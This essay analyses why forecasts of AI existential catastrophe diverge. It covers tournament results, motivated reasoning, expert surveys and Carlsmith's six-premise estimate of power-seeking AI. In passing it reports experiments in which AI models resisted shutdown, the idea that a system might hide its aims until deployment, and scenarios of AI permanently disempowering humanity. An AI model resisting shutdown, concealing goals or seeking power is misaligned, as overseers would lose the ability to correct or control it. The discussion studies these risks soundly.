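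Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse so severe that for at least a million years the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, not to anything the skeptics had told them.

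The groups' median odds of an AI catastrophe remained far apart. They started at 1 to 3 in the concerned group and 1 to 999 among the skeptics, a ratio of 333, and ended at 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, a ratio of 208. If two people began with the same odds, one of them would need more than eight independent findings, each doubling the odds, to reach odds 333 times as high as the other's. The groups had few direct observations about AI catastrophe to interpret differently, so most of the gap must come from their starting points and from the arguments and analogies they trusted.

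The groups did start from different analogies. The skeptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. Choosing between these analogies resembles choosing whether to count cabs by district or by hour. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, in which small differences can multiply.

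On other questions the groups were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking required in nearly all economically relevant fields. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

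Rosenberg and colleagues, citing Kunda, suggest motivated cognition as one possible reason why so much discussion led to little agreement. Another is that people's worldviews are hard to put into words. Their study couldn't separate these explanations. Participants also gave forecasts before the discussions began, and in Tetlock's 1989 experiment, people who had already stated an opinion became more one-sided when they expected to justify it. The forecasters may therefore have been defending their initial forecasts as much as conclusions they wanted to reach.

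### Why the evidence settles so little

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic, and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk from similar past cases, as an insurer does when it uses the accidents of similar drivers to estimate a driver's risk. The choice of cases might change that estimate by about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

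A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and governance, for which there is no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as a brain, but this leaves open whether anyone could control it.

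Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record is weak evidence of skill at estimating the risk of rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, and so hugely exaggerates the risk of one-in-a-million events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and those errors barely affect the second forecaster's score. With a common scoring method, showing reliably which forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

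So far, the tournament's short-term questions have also given little reason to believe one group over the other about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of them had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The institute also reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that people's accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

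Rapid progress in AI doesn't settle the matter either. The tournament's experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This should make anyone who expects slow change less confident. Yet in the 2023 study, progress in many capabilities was a weak test of the disagreement, because both groups already expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would come and what would follow.

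### What the estimates are still good for

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on these estimates, not to making them. They accept that a person can assign a probability to a unique event, and think forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

Asking people for numbers can also reveal disagreements that are hard to see from their words. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. One of the skeptics in the 2023 study considered 1 percent a high risk. Without the figures, a listener would probably have assumed that Khan thought doom less likely than the skeptic did.

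Combining estimates may also help. On the tournament questions resolved so far, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Averaging works well when people make different mistakes, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt its value here because most forecasters could share the same bias.

How much precision people need depends on the decision. Many skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one argued that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of a disaster on this scale called for the same response, so the dispute hardly mattered to that person. It matters a great deal to someone who weighs the expected harm against the losses from restricting AI, because a hundredfold difference in the probability estimate makes a hundredfold difference in the expected harm.

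Governments can't avoid the problem by ignoring the numbers, because deciding to leave AI unrestricted also requires an assumption about the danger. A commenter on the essay similarly asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

### A wide spread without a wish

The wording of a question can easily change people's estimates when so little constrains them. In an experiment on wording, the tournament's organizers also asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100, from any cause. The median was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

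The second figure is more than a million times smaller, but the new wording gave nobody a new reason to hope for a low number. People may have chosen 1 percent to mean "very unlikely" until the examples suggested something smaller. Experts who have thought about the question for years would presumably change their answers less. Still, differences this large can arise without any motive, so the spread of expert estimates shows only that a motive could have influenced them.

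### Who gains from which number

People on each side nevertheless accuse the other of believing what suits them. Critics usually say that developers gain from low estimates, because governments that fear a catastrophe may restrict their products. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Its employees could have a lot of money at stake, but their reasons for joining may depend on the danger being real.

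One holder of Anthropic shares addressed the charge in a comment on the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. The commenter admitted to biases from a social circle, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know, but felt sure that the value of the shares accounted for only a tiny fraction of the bias. The illusion of objectivity is a reason to doubt this, but the commenter volunteered several other biases and may be right that standing among colleagues matters more than money. Both groups in the 2023 study also said that seeing whether their own peers changed their minds would be among the most informative developments. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would infer that their peers had learned something new.

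Safety workers face the opposite charge. A high estimate makes their work more important, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a high "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They also say that people who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about existential risk may be more likely to take up forecasting. This selection can make a group's estimates high even if no member's wishes have influenced their estimate, so it is an alternative explanation to motivated reasoning.

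Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons why estimates might be too high. In a footnote, they say they find the opposite reasons less persuasive and leave them out because the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. This may be a fair rule for deciding policy, but using it to estimate the probability would be a mistake, much like the runner's when she checks only the discouraging findings about her knee.

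Anyone may also want the comfort of a low number, as the participants threatened with shocks did. Yet it is easy to think of a motive for nearly any answer:

| Person | Why she might want a low estimate | Why she might want a high one |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI developer | Fewer restrictions and more valuable shares | Her company's product seems powerful and its caution justified |
| Safety researcher | Hope that her work is succeeding | Her work seems urgent and attracts funding |
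| Professional forecaster | A reputation for staying calm | Some scoring methods punish a forecast near zero very heavily if the event happens |

A critic can use this table to explain away any estimate. If a developer's employee says 0.1 percent, the critic can say she is protecting her shares, and if she says 20 percent, that she is advertising. Tetlock and Levi made the same complaint about the dispute of the 1970s. Explaining an estimate by motive is worth little unless the critic says beforehand which motive should dominate, which way it should push estimates and who lacks it. Even then, the explanation only covers how a person reached her estimate, which might still be right.

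AI insiders aren't consistently more or less worried about AI than other groups. In the tournament, AI experts were more worried than superforecasters. But in Pew Research Center surveys, which one of the center's directors discussed in an interview with Robert Wiblin, AI insiders were far more optimistic than the American public. The two results don't contradict each other, because the surveys covered AI's effects on society generally. But a critic could portray insiders as either alarmist or complacent by choosing which result to cite.

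### Agreement about the present

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the pattern that the theory predicts. It compared what American adults and Anthropic staff expect from AI. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees were surveyed in August 2026. They said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

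The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75 percent of their own work by then, while employed adults thought it would be able to do 28 percent of theirs.

Anthropic's staff gain if AI advances quickly, and many other people may prefer to think their jobs are safe. So the groups disagree about the future, where the plausibility constraint is looser, and each leans toward the view it might want to be true.

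Differences in knowledge would produce the same pattern. Staff work with frontier models every day and have watched them improve. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of staff. The groups differed in their experience with AI even though they gave similar answers about its present abilities. Sacher and colleagues favor the knowledge explanation. Selection would also produce the pattern, since people who expect AI to stall have little reason to join an AI company. The response options differed too, because the public could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers, while staff could only skip a question.

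Another finding counts slightly against a motive. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. An employee who wanted to feel good about her company could have predicted rapid progress while denying that anyone would lose a job. Staff as a group didn't reason this way, although they might have reassured themselves in other ways.

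The survey also asked about AI's abilities, not about catastrophe. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 might conclude that AI is more dangerous than the public thinks, or that it will soon help make itself safe. A researcher could look for a financial motive by comparing employees who use the same models but own different numbers of shares. If those with more shares expected faster progress, differences in access to the models could not explain it, though the optimists might have chosen to keep more of their shares.

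### What AI experts have read

Experts also differ from one another in what they know. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with AI experience, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Although 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought people generally overstate them.

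Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. Only 21 percent said they knew well or fairly well what "instrumental convergence" means, which is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement.

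The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about it. Roughly a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, who need these terms for their work. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. This small group could have produced much of the correlation. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about 10 percent responded, so those interested in safety may have been more likely to take part.

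Ignorance does not seem to be the main reason for skepticism about AI risk. Field had participants read one of several short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the study and still ended with an estimate of 0.12 percent.

Field also asked how soon people wanted advanced AI, which comes closer to measuring a wish. When asked whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, those who wanted advanced AI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. People who want advanced AI may persuade themselves that an off switch will work, but people who already trust the off switch also have a good reason to want the technology sooner. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

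### Separating motive from its rivals

Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in AI safety, but they could follow applicants for jobs at AI developers and safety organizations and compare those who narrowly succeed with those who narrowly fail. The two groups should begin with similar estimates, so selection would not explain a later difference. New colleagues and inside information might explain it, so the researchers would also need to ask about matters that the job doesn't teach people about.

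A quicker test would have experts judge the methods of a study of whether AI systems resist being shut down, while varying the result they see. Some would read that the systems resisted, some that they complied, and some would see no result. As in the capital punishment experiments, a difference between the groups' judgments might reflect what people expected rather than what they wanted, so researchers would have to measure both. Researchers could also randomly assign experts to argue for a high or a low estimate before reading a mixed set of evidence. Any resulting bias would show that wanting to win an argument can change an expert's estimate, but it would not show how much salary or friends had already influenced that estimate.

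Rosenberg and colleagues have collected data that could be used for another test. They asked participants how their estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. In one such event, an organization that evaluates AI systems would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Whether this would happen was among the best questions they found for narrowing the dispute, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

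They illustrate a more informative question with a concerned person whose estimate is 25 percent. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, she expects to drop to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, to rise to 29.7. These figures fit together, because

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

Suppose the event happens and she stays at 25 percent, explaining that it was less important than she had thought. She might have learned something else in the meantime that justifies this. But if people on both sides regularly updated as promised when results supported their views, and found reasons not to when results didn't, knowledge and selection would explain the pattern poorly, because both were already in place when people made their promises. If people instead updated as promised in both cases, their wishes would probably not be distorting how they read new evidence,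 though those wishes could still have influenced their initial estimates.

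## A six-step estimate of AI catastrophe and how small shifts multiply

Someone who has no past cases to count can break a question into steps, estimate a probability for each step and multiply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the risk that AI systems will take power from humanity. Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on such risks. He published his reasons along with his numbers, so anyone can change his estimates slightly and see how the result changes. This shows how much a small bias could move such an estimate, but it isn't evidence that Carlsmith was biased.

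### Six premises

He asked whether all of the following would be true by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy: 65 percent.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
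4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization: 95 percent.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

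Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 5 percent, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. This category is broader than extinction, because people could survive such a catastrophe. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

He called the original figure highly unstable. It varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind, and between about 1 and 40 percent when he tried low and high estimates for the premises. He also warned that most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI, and that he could not fully correct for their influence. Moods are different from wishes, but Kunda proposed that wishes also steer what comes to mind. If different considerations coming to mind can move an estimate this much, a wish that works this way could presumably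 do the same.

### Other people's answers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to do the same, and Carlsmith reports their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, and assigned a probability of 0.1 percent to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this premise and the next one depend on instrumental convergence. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that AI systems would therefore pursue it regardless of the harm to humanity. He compares this to his own case, in which money would be useful to him but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

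| | Possible | Incentives | Safety harder | $1 trillion damage | Power lost | Catastrophe | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
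| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's total is about one in five million, but totals can differ a lot without any answer as extreme as his. Garfinkel's answers are all within 35 points of Carlsmith's, yet his total is about 13 times lower because none of his answers is higher than Carlsmith's. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. Excluding Thorstad's, the estimates in the table range from 65 to 90 percent on incentives, but from 5 to 95 percent on whether humanity would lose power for good.

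### A small tilt in every answer

Imagine a forecaster who agrees with Carlsmith on every premise but would like the total to be higher. Her wish multiplies the odds of each premise by 1.5. For the premise about safety, 40 percent means odds of 40 to 60, so her new answer is

0.40 ÷ 0.60 × 1.5 = 1

1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%

If she wanted a low total instead, she would divide the odds by 1.5 and get 31 percent. Doing this for all six premises gives the following:

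| Premise | Odds divided by 1.5 | Carlsmith | Odds multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 55% | 65% | 74% |
| Incentives | 73% | 80% | 86% |
| Safety harder | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| $1 trillion damage | 55% | 65% | 74% |
| Power lost | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| **Product** | **2.0%** | **5.1%** | **11.2%** |

No answer changes by more than 10 points, but the product more than doubles when the answers go up and falls by more than half when they go down.

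Each of these shifts would easily pass the plausibility constraint. Carlsmith gives arguments on both sides of the premise about safety. For example, developers might remove most power-seeking by selecting strongly against it in training, but a system might also hide its aims until after deployment. To get from 40 to 50 percent, the forecaster only has to find the argument about hidden aims slightly more convincing than Carlsmith did. Every shifted answer in the table also lies within the range of the reviewers' and superforecasters' answers, so a critic who compared her answers with theirs one at a time would find nothing odd.

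If she changed only her answer about humanity losing power, she would have to raise it from 40 to 87 percent to reach the same overall estimate. She would need a strong argument for that, but a weak one could be enough for each of the six small shifts. If she defends her answers separately, she also never has to defend the estimate she gets by multiplying them.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

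Six rough guesses will contain errors, some of which should cancel out. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the odds for each answer go up or down by a factor of 1.5. Of the 64 possible combinations, 46 give a total between 3 and 7 percent. Only one, in which all six answers go up, gives 11.2 percent. Someone who wants a high total pushes every answer up, and so regularly gets a result that independent errors would produce once in 64 tries.

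Answers that all lean one way don't show that the forecaster wanted a particular conclusion, because honest beliefs can also push every answer in the same direction. Kokotajlo's answers are all higher than Carlsmith's, but someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has good reason to expect both a trillion-dollar disaster and a failure to recover from it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares argues that people usually underestimate such links. If the early premises come true, whatever made them true probably makes the later ones more likely too.

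A researcher could partly separate the two by giving each premise to different people and not telling them what the answers were for. What people wanted the total to be would then be less likely to influence their estimates for the steps, though general optimism or pessimism still would. Many experts would probably guess the purpose anyway.

### Does the total seem right?

The forecaster can restore some of the constraint by looking at the product and asking whether she believes it. Carlsmith did this with his own estimate. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls noticing soon after publication that 5 percent was too low. He had given a 65 percent chance that the dangerous systems would be possible at all, so his total implied that if they did arrive, the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe was

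1 − 0.051 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 92%

He expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He considered the objection that fear can mislead, since someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't think a crash is more likely just because she expects to panic on the plane. But he decided his future self would know more about AI and deserved some trust.

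A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* reached a similar conclusion by restating the 5 percent risk as 95 percent confidence that there will be no such disaster, which seemed far too confident to the commenter. Someone else might find the same 5 percent alarmingly high.

The check is also weak because forecasters disagree so much that 2, 5 and 11 percent would all seem plausible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is reporting a gut feeling. If so, the forecaster is checking the product of her six estimates against a feeling that the same wish may have influenced.

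*My P(doom) is 17.42%* shows how much a check of this kind can change an estimate. Its author had earlier multiplied probabilities for 11 claims and got about 37.5 percent. The author thought this was far too high, adjusted for various biases and omissions, and ended at 3.38 percent, about a 17-fold cut in the odds. The correction may have been sensible. But correcting a total only when you dislike it is selective scrutiny, and one correction to the total can outweigh all the shifts in the steps.

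Comparing the product with a separate direct estimate at least reveals inconsistencies. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their median direct estimate was 1 percent. Part of this gap may come from the arithmetic, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, well below his overall estimate of 65 percent, and he worried that multiplying steps was itself at fault.

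*Predictable updating about AI risk* also describes a way to check an estimate without knowing which total is right. A person who reasons by Bayes' rule should never think there is more than a 50 percent chance that her estimate will later double, or more than a 10 percent chance that it will grow tenfold. Anyone who accepts Thorstad's figure should therefore think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that evidence will ever raise their estimate to 0.2 percent. A forecaster who finds that hard to believe has a reason to raise her estimate now. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled, and he thought the most likely explanation was that he had been wrong before.

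### Choosing the steps

Forecasters' wishes can also influence how they divide up a question. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each and arrived at 2 percent. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. A 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* uses this example to argue that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and warns that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

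Soares makes the same complaint about Carlsmith's report. If people tend to give each step a probability near 50 percent, multiplying six steps gives about 1.6 percent and multiplying three gives 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Soares's own answers came to 77 percent in three steps and 69 percent in six.

Someone who wants a high number can use the opposite trick. She can list many separate ways for a disaster to happen and slightly overestimate the probability of each. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error. Or she can break survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. As an illustration, Soares supposes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 percent) and a competent research culture (60 percent). Multiplying these gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

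Carlsmith replied that this is right only if survival requires all three, and he thought people might survive without some of them. He added that some arguments do need several things to be true, and that the skill is in finding the steps a particular argument needs. This seems right, but the forecaster still has to judge which steps those are, and like the lawyers in the cab problem, she can defend more than one choice.

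Small tilts change the total less when an estimate has fewer steps. Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again comes to about 5 percent. Multiplying or dividing each set of odds by 1.5 changes that total to 9.0 or 2.1 percent. If a forecaster states 5 percent directly, the same tilt changes it only to 7.3 or 3.4 percent. But a critic has no steps to examine in a direct estimate, so a larger bias may be easier to hide.

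### What evidence has settled since 2021

Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that planning might not be very useful for the tasks people want AI to do. That doubt is hard to maintain in 2026, when developers compete to sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks. It is also harder to defend a low probability that the systems he described will be possible by 2070, such as the 10 percent that one reviewer, David Wallace, gave.

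If both premises became certain and Carlsmith's other answers stayed the same, his total would rise to 9.9 percent. Shifting the four remaining premises down or up by the same factor of 1.5 would give totals from 4.9 to 17.8 percent. The highest total would be 3.7 times the lowest, compared with 5.7 times when all six premises were uncertain. Rapid progress in AI can therefore raise the estimate while leaving much of the room for bias.

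Newer evidence on whether AI systems will seek power can be interpreted in different ways. In 2025 Palisade Research reported experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down. Neel Nanda, who had also reviewed Carlsmith's report, investigated and concluded that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This suggests that a capable system won't necessarily take a careless instruction literally, but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do. Thorstad acknowledges that a system hoping to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it.

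The evidence is sparser on whether humanity would lose power permanently. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. That is little evidence about later systems, so forecasters have to rely on analogies. Soares expects people to waste any warning from a smaller AI disaster, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that nuclear accidents much smaller than the pandemic, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had led to strong reactions. Both comparisons are reasonable, and what a forecaster wants to be true could determine which one she finds more convincing.

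Whether such a loss of power would be a catastrophe depends partly on what a person values, so no observation can settle it. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' estimate of 40 percent.

### Points and ratios

A given tilt in odds has very different effects on large and small probabilities. Here is what happens when a wish doubles the odds:

| Before | After | Change in percentage points | Ratio of the probabilities |
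|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Someone who wants to play down the change in the last row can accurately call it a tenth of a percentage point, and someone who wants to emphasize it can just as accurately say that the risk has doubled.

Whether the ratio or the change in percentage points matters more depends on the decision. Suppose a government would impose strict limits on AI only if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.15 percent. Raising the estimate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would then reverse its decision. If the threshold were 20 percent, raising the estimate from 5 to 9.5 percent would not change the decision, even though that is a much larger increase in percentage points. For a funder who divides money among several dangers in proportion to expected harm, the ratio matters most. For an outcome that would kill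 all 8 billion people, a tenth of a percentage point amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

Applying the experiments on wishful thinking to AI also depends on whether the shift is measured in percentage points or in odds. In Qiao's experiment with urns and carts, a bonus raised the average probability estimate by 1.7 percentage points. Adding 1.7 points to the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI would make it 2.1 percent, more than five times as high. But going from 50 to 51.7 percent multiplies the odds by 1.07, and multiplying the odds by that amount would raise 0.38 percent to only 0.41 percent.

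Under Mayraz's rule, a wish multiplies the weight of each possibility. When there are only two possibilities, this also multiplies the odds, so the rule supports using odds in the calculation. But the experiments that support his rule did not involve probabilities near 0.38 percent, so it is uncertain whether wishes affect very small estimates this way.
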